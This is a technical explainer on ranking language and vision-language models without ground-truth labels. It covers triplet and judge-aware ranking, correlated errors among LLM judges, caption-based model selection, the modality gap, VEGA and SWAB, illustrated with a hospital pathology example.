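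The tests had another advantage that a real user would lack. The researchers used the target labels to select target X-rays so that pneumonia was as common among them as in the source. They describe this as an experimental control, not a requirement of the method, but they don't report how well the ranking works without it.

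## Ranking language models by comparing their answers

Suppose the hospital laboratory also wants a language model to summarise its pathology reports. One model writes "the margin is clear of tumour" and another writes "no tumour at the resection edge". Both may be correct, but counting identical answers, which works for classifiers, would record a disagreement. Comparing free-text answers requires a way to judge whether two answers match, or which is better.

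One option that takes little compute is a word-overlap measure such as ROUGE, one version of which compares the two-word sequences in two texts. The two sentences above have none in common. "The margin is not clear of tumour" means the opposite of the first sentence but contains four of the first sentence's five two-word sequences. The alternative is to have a language model read both answers and choose the better one. This handles differences in wording better, but the model may be wrong about the medicine, and the laboratory has no answer key to test which models judge well.

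### Triplet ranking

*Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) avoids choosing a judge by having every model judge the others in groups of three. The two better models in a group should both vote against the worst one, just as an expert and a reasonably knowledgeable person should both be able to spot a novice.

A model judges two other models' answers to a question by answering it too and choosing the answer closer to its own. In the paper's example, three models answer four, three and two of five questions correctly. The best model's answers match the middle model's on three questions and the worst model's on two. The middle model's answers match the best model's on three questions and the worst model's on one. The best and middle models therefore both rank the worst model below the other model they judge.

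The greedy version of the method ranks a whole zoo as follows:

1. Start with any three models and drop the one that the other two vote against. Add another model, drop the worst of the three again, and continue until every model has had a turn. The two that remain are the top two, in random order.
2. Repeat this with the dropped models to find the next two, and so on.
3. Use the top-ranked model as the judge to order each later pair.

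For 40 models, this takes 380 group comparisons. The full version uses all 9,880 possible groups of three. Every model starts with a reputation of 1. For each pair of models, the others vote on which is better, and each vote counts in proportion to the voter's reputation. A model's new reputation is the share of the other models that it beats or ties with. The voting repeats until the reputations stabilize.

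Let the three accuracies be aᵢ > aⱼ > aₖ, and let m be the largest share of questions on which two of the models give the same wrong answer. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that both better models vote against the worst one if:

aₖ < aᵢ + aⱼ − 1 − m

The two better models are both right on at least aᵢ + aⱼ − 1 of the questions, while the worst model can match either of them on at most aₖ + m. If the better two have accuracies of 90% and 80%, they match on at least 70% of questions. If m is 10%, comparing answers is then certain to identify the worst model when its accuracy is below 60%. The method often works even when this condition isn't met. If the models' errors are independent and their wrong answers never match, the better two should match each other more often than either matches the worst, whatever their accuracies.

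In the 2024 tests, the researchers ranked models from a pool of 40 by their summaries of news articles, using ROUGE to compare the summaries. They scored each method by the rank-biased overlap between its ranking and the "true" one, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of the ranking. On 3,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles, the full version scored 0.889 and the greedy version 0.885. A method that compared each summary with the most common two-word sequences in all the models' summaries scored 0.805. But the "true" ranking also came from comparing summaries with a reference text, so these results don't show that readers would agree with it. In a small test against human preferences, the full version ranked four chat models correctly except that it swapped the middle two.

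Triplet ranking did very badly on simulated multiple-choice questions with few options. On a yes-or-no question, any two models that are wrong give the same answer, so weak models raise each other's rankings.

### Estimating each judge's reliability

The full version gives a model more influence as a judge if it does well as a contestant. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate the two things separately, so the judges can come from outside the zoo. Each judge sees two models' answers to the same question and chooses one, and a tie counts as half a win for each. With s for a model's quality and γ for a judge's reliability:

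probability that judge k prefers model i to model j = 1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ · (sᵢ − sⱼ)))

If one model scores 1 point higher than another, a judge with a reliability of 3 prefers it 95% of the time, compared with 73% for a reliability of 1 and 52% for a reliability of 0.1. Setting every reliability to 1 gives the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into a ranking.

The method finds the qualities and reliabilities that together make the observed choices most probable. A judge whose choices fit the estimated ranking gets a high reliability, while one whose choices look random gets a reliability near zero and has little influence on the ranking.

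The choices depend only on the products γₖ · (sᵢ − sⱼ), so some restrictions are needed to get a unique answer. Adding 5 to every quality leaves these products unchanged, and so does doubling every quality while halving every reliability. The qualities must therefore add up to 0, and the reliabilities must multiply to 1. At least two models must also differ in quality, because otherwise the reliabilities would have no effect on the choices. Every reliability must be positive, because otherwise the reversed ranking with negative reliabilities would fit the data equally well. The method thus assumes that judges tend to prefer the better model.

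With enough comparisons, the errors in the estimates are approximately normal, and their size can be calculated from how quickly the fit worsens as the estimates change. A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The interval for the difference between two models is calculated the same way, and if it includes zero, the data are not enough to tell which model is better. In simulations, the intervals contained the true quality about 95% of the time. Intervals from the standard model, which treats all judges as equally reliable, contained it less often, and adding data lowered the rate further because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.

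The researchers also used ten language models to judge 20 chat models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Weighting the judges gave a rank correlation of 0.9955 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.9699 when all judges counted equally. With 20 models, 0.9955 is equivalent to swapping three pairs of neighbours. Weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but its lead over Claude-v1 (0.728 to 0.725) was much smaller than the margin of about 0.21 on each score. In another test, with six weaker judges and two stronger ones, weighting raised the rank correlation from 0.83 to 0.92. That test favoured weighting because the reference was the weighted method's own ranking on the full data.

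Xu, Tan and colleagues note that γ measures how sharply a judge distinguishes models along the estimated ranking, not whether it is objectively correct. Their model also assumes that judges' errors are independent given quality and reliability. Triplet ranking makes a similar assumption by requiring m to be small.

### When most models share a mistake

Suppose five models answer 100 questions and all are right on 60. On the other 40, models A and B are right, while C, D and E give the same wrong answers, perhaps because they learned them from the same outdated guideline.

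| | True accuracy | Average match with the other four models | Match with the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 70% | 60% |
| C, D and E | 60% | 80% | 100% |

Both agreement scores and full triplet ranking put the two perfect models last. When full triplet ranking compares A with C, B votes for A, but D and E vote for C. After one round, A and B each have a reputation of 0.25, because they only tie with each other, while C, D and E each have a reputation of 1. So C beats A by 2 weighted votes to 0.25 in the next round, and the ranking stays that way.

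The greedy version's result depends on the order in which it takes the models. If A and B are both in the first group of three, which happens with probability 3 in 10 in a random order, they outvote C, D and E one at a time and finish on top. Judge-aware ranking with these five models as judges would estimate high reliability for C, D and E and near-zero reliability for A and B. More questions of the same kind would only increase its confidence in these estimates.

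If all five models made the same mistake, their ranking would not change, because every model's accuracy would fall equally. Errors that only some of the models share can distort the ranking. Both kinds of error are a problem for estimating accuracy.

### Consistent and wrong

Another label-free score is how consistently a model answers different versions of the same question. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, using 200 questions from each of four sets of financial questions. They altered the questions in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing them or reordering the options, and made three variants of each alteration.

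Of 23,170 observations, each covering one question and one type of alteration, 8.7% had a wrong answer. In 5.2% of all observations, the model was wrong with a consistency of at least 0.8, so a filter that accepted answers at that threshold would keep 60% of the errors. Consistency was still informative, since the error rate was 5.8% in the accepted group and 34% in the rest. Within the accepted group, however, agreement between answers does not show whether they are right.

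Zhang and colleagues emphasise that 77.7% of the consistent errors were identical across all variants, and that changing the threshold made little difference. Both findings are weaker than they look. On multiple-choice questions, one different answer among the four lowers the consistency score to 0.59, so any threshold from 0.6 upwards requires all four to match. The three multiple-choice sets account for 942 of the 1,213 consistent errors, exactly the number with identical answers. The 77.7% therefore seems to reflect the question format, a problem that doesn't affect the 60% figure.

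The two models were also both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 common items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. Some of this excess may reflect difficult questions.

Ranking models by consistency can also put them in the wrong order. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question from older models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On average, 89% of gpt-4.1's answers to a question were the same, compared with 82% for the smaller gpt-4.1-mini. But gpt-4.1's most common answer was right on 48% of questions, compared with 52% for gpt-4.1-mini. In a smaller repeat, both were right on 48%, and gpt-4.1 was again more consistent.

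### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest measurement of how often models make the same mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time among 71 models on one leaderboard (33% by chance) and 42% of the time among 349 models on another (13% by chance). Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

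Newer results suggest the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the votes didn't show which one.

One way to express the loss is to ask how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then:

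effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

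Errors are more correlated among stronger models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Question difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason for the correlation. Adjusting for difficulty left the average correlation between frontier models almost unchanged on this benchmark, but lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

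### Outside judges, better weights and labelled examples

An outside judge stops models from voting for themselves, but it may still favour models similar to it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that all nine judges tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%, so the judge reversed their order.

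Kim and colleagues found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would also give. Judges understate the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes reject.

Mixing different kinds of judges helps more. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and smaller open-weight ones. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just the three frontier models from different companies did better, at 93.3%, but on a second dataset the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

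Kohli tested whether better weights could make a panel of judges more accurate. One method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Another weights judges by their accuracy on labelled examples. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene, no labels | Weights from labels | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relations between sentences (MNLI) | 72.0 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 71.8 |
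| Logical relations between sentences (SNLI) | 77.7 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| More plausible explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Better of two responses (RewardBench) | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 95.5 |

On three of the four tasks, the best judge alone did clearly better than any of these ways of combining all nine, but finding that judge requires labels.

How much a few labelled examples help depends on how they are used. Hossain and colleagues used 100 labels to choose between voting rules, which improved precision by only 0.12 percentage points, a gain that could be due to chance. Labels can also correct a judge's verdicts, but Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, its verdicts can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

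For ranking, the best questions to label are again those on which the models disagree. In the five-model example, a correct label for any of the 40 disputed questions would favour A and B. To estimate accuracy, the laboratory also needs to check questions on which the models agree. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring consistent errors on a small labelled sample before relying on consistency in a new field. At the error rate they found, 56 randomly chosen answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one consistent error.

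## Using text in place of missing images

Comparing models' answers requires inputs for the models to answer, and the laboratory that is still planning its study has no photographs.

Zohar and colleagues therefore tested VLMs on written captions of the missing photographs. They called the task language-only vision model selection (LOVM). Their 23 datasets have between 2 and 1,000 classes each, and each dataset serves as the target in turn. Some contain ordinary photographs of pets, cars or flowers, and others contain satellite images, retina scans or tissue slides. A few require the model to count objects or judge a distance. *Bridge the Modality and Capability Gaps in Vision-Language Model Selection* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2024) recalculated the models' accuracies and added eight models from the BLIP and BEiT-3 families, which increased the number of VLMs from 35 to 43.

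### From captions to a predicted accuracy

Zohar and colleagues proposed a simple method as a baseline, which Yi and colleagues call ModelGPT. It has five steps:

1. Ask a language model (GPT-3.5 in the original tests) to write 50 captions for each class and to list synonyms for each class name. The laboratory would get 450 captions.
2. Convert the captions, synonyms and class names into vectors with the VLM's text encoder, the part of the model that processes text. Add random noise to the caption vectors.
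3. Classify each caption as if it were an image. The share classified correctly is the caption accuracy.
4. Calculate several scores for how closely the captions and synonyms match their own class and how well the classes are separated.
5. Fit a linear model to the source datasets, where the true accuracies are known, and apply it to the target:

predicted accuracy = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + b

Here s₁, s₂, … are the scores, and the fit determines the weights w₁, w₂, … and the constant b. One of the scores can be the VLM's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

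Zohar and colleagues added the noise because captions are too easy to classify without it. Even when they asked GPT-3.5 for "long and confusing" captions, many models classified nearly all of them correctly on many datasets. One likely reason is that a caption often names its class, as in "An adorable dog perfect for cuddles and playtime." A moderate amount of noise brought caption accuracy closer to image accuracy, but adding more made the match worse again.

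Two of the scores in step 4 turned out to matter most for predicting accuracy:

class dispersion = average similarity between a caption and its own class name

silhouette = average similarity between a class's captions and the closest other class name

Class dispersion and silhouette both use cosine similarity. Their names are misleading, because a high class dispersion means that the captions are close to their own class, and a high silhouette means that they are also close to a wrong class.

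### What the first results show

The table gives Zohar and colleagues' results for top-1 accuracy, the ordinary share of correct answers.

| Scores used | Top-5 recall | Kendall's correlation | Error in predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.452 | 0.177 | 0.220 |
| Caption accuracy | 0.226 | 0.058 | 0.176 |
| Class separation | 0.252 | −0.014 | 0.143 |
| ImageNet and caption accuracy | 0.461 | 0.223 | 0.176 |
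| ImageNet accuracy and class separation | 0.461 | 0.096 | 0.141 |

The 23 datasets have 115 places in their true top fives. Ranking by class-separation scores found 29 of the models in these places, ranking by ImageNet accuracy found 52, and a random order would find about 16. Combining text with ImageNet accuracy found 53. The gain was slightly larger, from 58 to 62, with accuracy averaged over the classes as the performance measure. In Yi and colleagues' tests with 43 models, ModelGPT had a top-5 recall of 0.446, compared with 0.443 for ImageNet accuracy.

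Text did much better at predicting accuracy. Class-separation scores cut the error from 0.220 to 0.143, and adding ImageNet accuracy barely helped. The predictions were still rough, explaining only 55% of the variation in true accuracy.

The comparison favours text in two ways. First, it used ImageNet accuracy directly as the prediction, so a model with 70% accuracy on ImageNet would be predicted to score 70% on every dataset. The text scores went through a linear model, which could learn from the other datasets that accuracy is usually lower.

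The text results are also the best from the 127 combinations of scores that Zohar and colleagues tried. The top-5 recall of 0.252 comes from the silhouette score alone, which had an error of 0.223. The error of 0.143 comes from silhouette and class dispersion together. Using all six text scores gave a recall of 0.217 and an error of 0.165. Reporting the best combination is a mild form of leakage, since a laboratory without labels couldn't find out which one works best on its own dataset.

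### Why difficulty is easier to predict than the best model

Suppose three models have accuracies of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82 on an easy dataset and 0.50, 0.46 and 0.42 on a hard one. One method predicts 0.86 for every model on the easy dataset and 0.46 for every model on the hard one. Its average error is under 0.03, but it doesn't rank the models. Another method predicts 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72 on both datasets. It ranks the models perfectly, but its average error is 0.20.

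Text scores are more like the first method, and ImageNet accuracy the second. A list of class names contains a lot of information about a dataset's difficulty. Two hundred car models are harder to tell apart than ten everyday objects, and their names are also closer together in a text encoder's vector space. Names also hint at how common the subject was in the VLMs' training data. In *Pre-training Concept Frequency is predictive of CLIP Zero-shot Performance*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues linked a VLM's performance on a concept to how often the concept occurs in that data. Much of this information is the same for every model in the zoo, so it doesn't help to rank them.

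The text scores also don't measure the image encoder, even though zero-shot classification of photographs uses both encoders. Two VLMs with the same text encoder and different image encoders would get identical text scores, even if one of the image encoders captured almost no useful information about tissue.

The linear model may make the ranking worse because its weights have to fit differences between datasets as well as between models, and the two can require weights with opposite signs. If captions match their class names more closely on easier datasets, class dispersion gets a positive weight. But Zohar and colleagues found that larger models had lower class dispersion. Since larger models are often more accurate, a positive weight would tend to rank them too low.

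### The modality gap

A VLM's image vectors and text vectors form two separate clusters, even when the images and texts have the same content. This offset is called the modality gap. For an image x and a matching text t, Yi and colleagues define the gap vector as:

g = image vector of x − text vector of t

To measure the gap for a whole class, they scale all the vectors to length 1, subtract the class name's vector from each image vector, and average the differences.

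A gap doesn't necessarily make captions a bad substitute. If an image vector equals the caption vector t plus a gap g, its match with the vector y of a class name is:

(t + g) · y = t · y + g · y

If g · y is the same for every class, the gap changes every score by the same amount, and the model gives the same answer for the image as for the caption. Suppose a caption of a tumour scores 0.80 for "tumour" and 0.75 for "healthy tissue". If the gap lowers both scores by 0.55, the image scores 0.25 and 0.20, and the answer is still "tumour". If the gap lowers the "healthy tissue" score by only 0.48, the image scores 0.25 for "tumour" and 0.27 for "healthy tissue", so the model misclassifies the image even though it classified the caption correctly.

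Zohar and colleagues relied on earlier research that found the gap to be roughly constant and harmless in this way, but Yi and colleagues found that it varies. On ImageNet, the gap vectors of individual images had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 with the dataset's mean gap vector and 0.85 with the mean for their own class, so one shared correction would miss much of the gap.

They also tested the captions directly by generating 50 for each ImageNet class and comparing all 43 VLMs' accuracy on these captions with their accuracy on the real test images. The two matched poorly. Across the whole benchmark, ranking the models by text scores alone gave a top-5 recall of 0.216. Correcting the captions with gap vectors taken from related classes raised this to 0.371, so the gap explains part of the problem, but ranking by the corrected captions was still worse than ranking by ImageNet accuracy.

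### Why LogME failed on captions

Transferability measures such as LEEP and LogME need labels. The captions are labeled because the language model wrote each one for a known class, so Yi and colleagues applied these measures to the captions. LogME had a top-5 recall of 0.191 and a Kendall's correlation of −0.014, and LEEP had 0.161 and 0.014. Neither recall is far above the 0.12 expected from a random order.

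Yi and colleagues attribute the failure to the modality gap, because these measures were designed for images from the target dataset. When LogME is applied to captions, it scores only the text vectors, so the score is weak evidence of whether the image encoder can distinguish the classes.

However, the near-zero correlation is less informative than it looks, because the benchmark calculates it only over models in both the predicted and the true top five. A recall of 0.191 means that the two lists share about one model on average, so most datasets probably get the default value of zero no matter how well LogME ranks the other models. The class-separation scores in the 2023 results also have a correlation of −0.014, which is the average of −1/3 on one dataset of flowers and zero on the other 22.

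*Learning to Rank Pre-trained Vision-Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead reports the correlation over all 31 CLIP models, using ten datasets. It was 0.32 for caption scores and 0.17 for class-separation scores. Caption scores therefore put about 66% of pairs of models in the right order, which is better than guessing but not good enough to choose a model with confidence.

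### Tasks whose difficulty is visual

Captions are a particularly poor test when the hard part of a task is seeing something rather than understanding words. For example, the caption "Five cubes on a grey table" already contains the answer to a counting task, so a text encoder can match it to the class "five" without being able to count. Captions that state a distance or the grade of disease in a retina scan have the same problem.

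The table shows the error in predicted accuracy on some of Zohar and colleagues' datasets.

| Target dataset | ImageNet accuracy | Caption accuracy | ImageNet accuracy and text scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects (CLEVR) | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Distance to objects (CLEVR) | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Distance in natural images (KITTI) | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Distance in synthetic scenes (DMLab) | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
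| Retina scans | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Tissue slides (PCam) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Country where a photograph was taken | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Species of flower | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Textures (DTD) | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Satellite images (RESISC45) | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Caption accuracy predicted performance better than ImageNet accuracy did on all the counting and distance tasks, but mainly because ImageNet accuracy was so far off. Caption accuracy was still off by between 15 and 37 percentage points. On tissue slides, which are closest to the hospital's problem, its error was 34 points.

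Besides the failures on visual tasks, combining text with ImageNet accuracy gave an error of 43 points on flowers, where ImageNet accuracy alone was almost exactly right. A plausible explanation is that classes can be easier to tell apart by picture than by name, or the reverse. The names of two flowers may mean little to a text encoder even if the flowers look quite different. The reverse could be true of countries, since "Norway" and "Sweden" are distinct words but a photograph of a forest could come from either.

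The smallest errors may not mean that the method predicted individual models' accuracy well. An error of only 0.01 for each model on textures would be remarkable, because Ding and colleagues' results include models with accuracies from 0.35 to 0.68 on that dataset. A method that precise should also rank the models very well, and this one did not. Overestimates for some models seem to have cancelled underestimates for others. If so, the errors of 0.02 for retina scans and 0.03 for tissue slides show that the method predicted the zoo's average accuracy on those datasets, but they don't show that a hospital could rely on its prediction for a particular model.

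A description may also leave out what makes the photographs difficult. *Will It Zero-Shot?* (Robbins, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of telling monarch butterflies from viceroys, which look alike and whose names have other meanings. The class names are the same whether the user has well-lit pictures of pinned specimens or blurred ones from a phone.

### Generated images

Robbins and colleagues replace the missing photographs with generated images to predict how well a single VLM will recognise each class, whereas ModelGPT is meant to rank a collection of models. GPT-4o writes realistic captions for a class, and the image generator SDXL-Lightning turns them into 20 pictures. Prompting the generator with only "a photo of" the class produced pictures that were too similar to one another.

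The method calculates two scores from the VLM's vectors for these pictures. The first is a consistency score. For picture k of class i, with vector Iᵢₖ, it compares directions in the image space with directions in the text space:

consistency = the smallest value, over all other classes j, of cos(Iᵢₖ − Īⱼ, Tᵢ − Tⱼ)

Īⱼ is the average vector of the images of class j, and Tᵢ and Tⱼ are the vectors of the two class names. If moving from "healthy tissue" to "tumour" changes the text vector in the same direction as it changes the image vector, the score is close to 1. Taking the minimum picks out the class most likely to cause confusion. Subtracting one image vector from another also cancels any part of the modality gap the two classes share, so the score doesn't require image and text vectors to be close together.

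The second score is a version of the silhouette score that uses both pictures and text. For each picture, a is its distance from its own class and b is its distance from the nearest other class. Both include the distance to the class's average picture and, with 2.5 times the weight, the distance to its name. The score is:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

This score is positive if the picture is closer to its own class. This is the usual definition, so here a high value does mean good separation. Robbins and colleagues add four times this score to the consistency score and average the result over the pictures of the class.

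They compared the scores with true accuracy on ten datasets, including aircraft, birds, food and satellite images. They also built text-only versions of both scores by replacing the pictures with captions. Adding generated images substantially improved the predictions over text alone. The thesis *Will CLIP Zero-Shot, Using Text to Predict Zero-Shot Image Classification* found that text vectors can still predict which classes CLIP recognises well.

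Another advantage of generated pictures is that the user can look at them. If the laboratory asks for tissue under a microscope and gets a textbook drawing, it knows that the prediction is worthless and can reword the description. Such a misunderstanding would be harder to notice with captions.

It's unclear how well this would work for the hospital. None of the ten datasets contains medical images, and a generator trained on few stained tissue samples may produce pictures that look realistic to most people but not to a pathologist. Image generators may also use a text encoder from a VLM, as Stable Diffusion does. The generator and the VLM under test could then have the same error, and the generated pictures would make the VLM's error look correct. Accurately predicting which classes are hard for one model also doesn't show that the method can rank forty models, for the same reason that predicting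 a dataset's difficulty doesn't.

### Real photographs without labels

Once the laboratory has taken its first photographs, it no longer needs a substitute for images. Ding and colleagues' method, Visual-Textual Graph Alignment (VEGA), ranks VLMs using only unlabelled target images and the class names. The idea is that a good VLM should arrange the images of different classes in the same pattern as the class names. If a model's text vectors for "muscle" and "connective tissue" are close together and "fat" is far from both, its image vectors for those classes should be arranged the same way.

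The method has four steps:

1. Classify every image with the VLM, and group the images by predicted class.
2. Calculate how closely the images match the names of their predicted classes. This is the model's average confidence, with the same scaling factor of 20 for every model.
3. Calculate the distance between every pair of class names, and between every pair of image groups. Find the correlation r between the two sets of distances.
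4. Add the average confidence to (r + 1)/2, which converts the correlation to a scale from 0 to 1. Rank the models by the total.

For the distance between two groups of images, VEGA uses the Bhattacharyya distance, which takes the spread of each group into account. With means μ₁ and μ₂, covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, and Σ for the average of the two matrices:

distance = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln(|Σ| / √(|Σ₁||Σ₂|))

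The first term is large when the groups are far apart relative to their spread, and the second is large when their spreads differ. Each group needs many images. If a model's vectors have 512 numbers, the covariance matrix of a group with 512 or fewer images has a determinant of zero, which leaves the second term undefined without some adjustment. Ten thousand photographs of nine tissue types would probably be enough for the common types but might not be for rare ones.

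The table gives average results for 31 CLIP models on ten datasets. Kendall's correlation here is computed over all 31 models. The last column is the true accuracy of the model each method ranked first.

| Method | Information about the target | Top-5 recall | Kendall's correlation | Accuracy of chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-separation scores | Text | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Caption scores | Text | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
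| Average confidence | Images and class names | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| VEGA | Images and class names | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Best available model | | | | 0.66 |

Top-5 recall was more than twice as high with real images as with captions. Most of the improvement came from having images rather than from VEGA's method, since average confidence did nearly as well as VEGA and chose equally accurate models. Ding and colleagues calculated confidence with the same scaling for every model, which may have improved its results. Using images made less difference to the chosen model's accuracy, which was four percentage points below the best model's with images and seven points below with captions.

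VEGA had a clearer lead when the models were more varied. Ding and colleagues also tested 17 models from ten training methods, including BiomedCLIP and the pathology model QuiltNet. VEGA's correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for average confidence. The models chosen using VEGA had an average accuracy of 0.67, the same after rounding as the best available models, while those chosen using average confidence averaged 0.63. None of the ten datasets contains medical images, so the test doesn't show whether VEGA's scores would reflect QuiltNet's strengths on tissue images.

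VEGA can also choose the wording of the class descriptions, which affects a VLM's accuracy. Ding and colleagues combined ten CLIP models with ten templates, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and ranked the 100 combinations. The correlation between VEGA's ranking and the true order was 0.56.

VEGA made its worst choice among the 31 CLIP models on handwritten digits, where it picked a model with an accuracy of 0.58 although another had 0.76. Caption scores picked one with 0.73. Like other label-free scores, VEGA can fail to detect that a model consistently confuses two digits. The correlation between distances would reveal this only if the confusion disturbed the overall pattern of the classes.

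## Transferring class statistics from related datasets

A laboratory without photographs of its own can still run a whole model zoo on existing labelled datasets, which cover everyday objects, satellite images and several kinds of medical image. Yi and colleagues use such source datasets in a method called SWAB (VLM Selection With gAp Bridging). For every source class, they measure each model's rank among the models and its modality gap, the offset between its image and text vectors. SWAB then transfers these statistics to target classes with similar names.

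### The capability gap

The simplest way to use source datasets is to choose the model that does best on them overall, but that model may do badly on the target. Yi and colleagues call the difference between a model's overall rank and its rank on a particular dataset the capability gap. For example, a model that ranks 5th overall but 30th on tissue slides has a gap of 25.

To show that ranks vary a lot, they ranked 43 VLMs on each of 23 datasets. On average, a model's best and worst ranks differed by 38.86 places, out of a possible 42. They conclude that the top model on one dataset could well be among the worst on another.

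This number understates how consistent the models are because it depends only on each model's two most extreme results, which are usually far apart across 23 datasets. If the models were ranked randomly on every dataset, the average difference would be about 39.3. The real rankings are far from random, since ranking the models by ImageNet accuracy finds far more of the best ones than chance would.

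The average difference also changed a lot between versions of the paper. The first version, *Bridge the Modality and Capacity Gaps in Vision-Language Model Selection* (2024), gave 28 places for 35 models. Adding eight models could have raised this to about 37 at most, so the recalculated accuracies presumably explain the rest of the increase.

In tests by Kwon and colleagues, the success of the ImageNet ranking varied widely by dataset. It identified all five of the best models on one satellite dataset, and four of the five on cars, textures and the small photographs of CIFAR-100. It identified none on retina scans, tissue slides, pictures of written sentences or any of the three distance tasks. The capability gap is therefore a much more serious problem for medical images than for pictures of cars.

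### Matching classes by name

SWAB uses class names to decide which source classes are relevant. A separate text encoder, MPNet, converts each name into a vector φ. The cost of using source class i for target class j is:

cost = 1 − cos(φ(name of i), φ(name of j))

SWAB then replaces each cost with its exponential, which makes the differences larger.

The next step, optimal transport, turns the costs into weights. It is easiest to understand as a delivery problem. The source classes are warehouses and the target classes are shops. With kₛ source classes and kₜ target classes, each warehouse holds 1/kₛ of the goods and each shop needs 1/kₜ of them. The cost is the price of moving one unit from a warehouse to a shop. Optimal transport finds the cheapest plan that empties every warehouse and fills every shop. With γᵢⱼ for the amount that goes from i to j, the problem is:

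minimise Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ · costᵢⱼ

with Σⱼ γᵢⱼ = 1/kₛ for every source class i, and Σᵢ γᵢⱼ = 1/kₜ for every target class j

The amounts γᵢⱼ form the transport matrix. The fixed totals are called uniform margins, and they treat all classes as equally important.

Suppose the target classes are "tumour" and "healthy tissue", and the source dataset has skin photographs in three classes. The similarities in this table are invented.

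| Source class | Similarity to "tumour" | Similarity to "healthy tissue" | Amount sent to "tumour" | Amount sent to "healthy tissue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Mole | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Normal skin | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1/3 |

"Mole" is more similar to "tumour" than to "healthy tissue", but half of its goods go to "healthy tissue" because "skin cancer" already fills two-thirds of the demand for "tumour" and all goods must be delivered.

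Multiplying the amounts by kₜ, which is 2 here, makes the weights for each target class add up to 1. Two-thirds of the statistics for "tumour" then come from skin cancer and one-third from moles. For "healthy tissue", one-third come from moles and two-thirds from normal skin. These weights depend only on the class names, so they are the same for every VLM in the zoo.

### Shifting the captions

SWAB first uses the weights to correct the captions that stand in for the missing images. For each VLM, it calculates a gap vector gᵢ for every source class from that class's images and name. The estimated gap vector for target class j is a weighted average of these:

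estimated gap vector for j = kₜ · Σᵢ γᵢⱼ · gᵢ

SWAB adds this vector to the vector of every caption written for class j, which should move the captions closer to where the model would put real images.

In the earlier example, the tumour caption scores 0.80 for "tumour" and 0.75 for "healthy tissue", although the model would misclassify the matching photograph. Suppose the gap vector for skin cancer lowers these scores by 0.57 and 0.47, and the one for moles by 0.51 and 0.50. The weighted averages of these reductions are 0.55 and 0.48, so the shifted caption scores 0.25 for "tumour" and 0.27 for "healthy tissue". The model now misclassifies the caption too, as it should if the caption is to stand in for the photograph.

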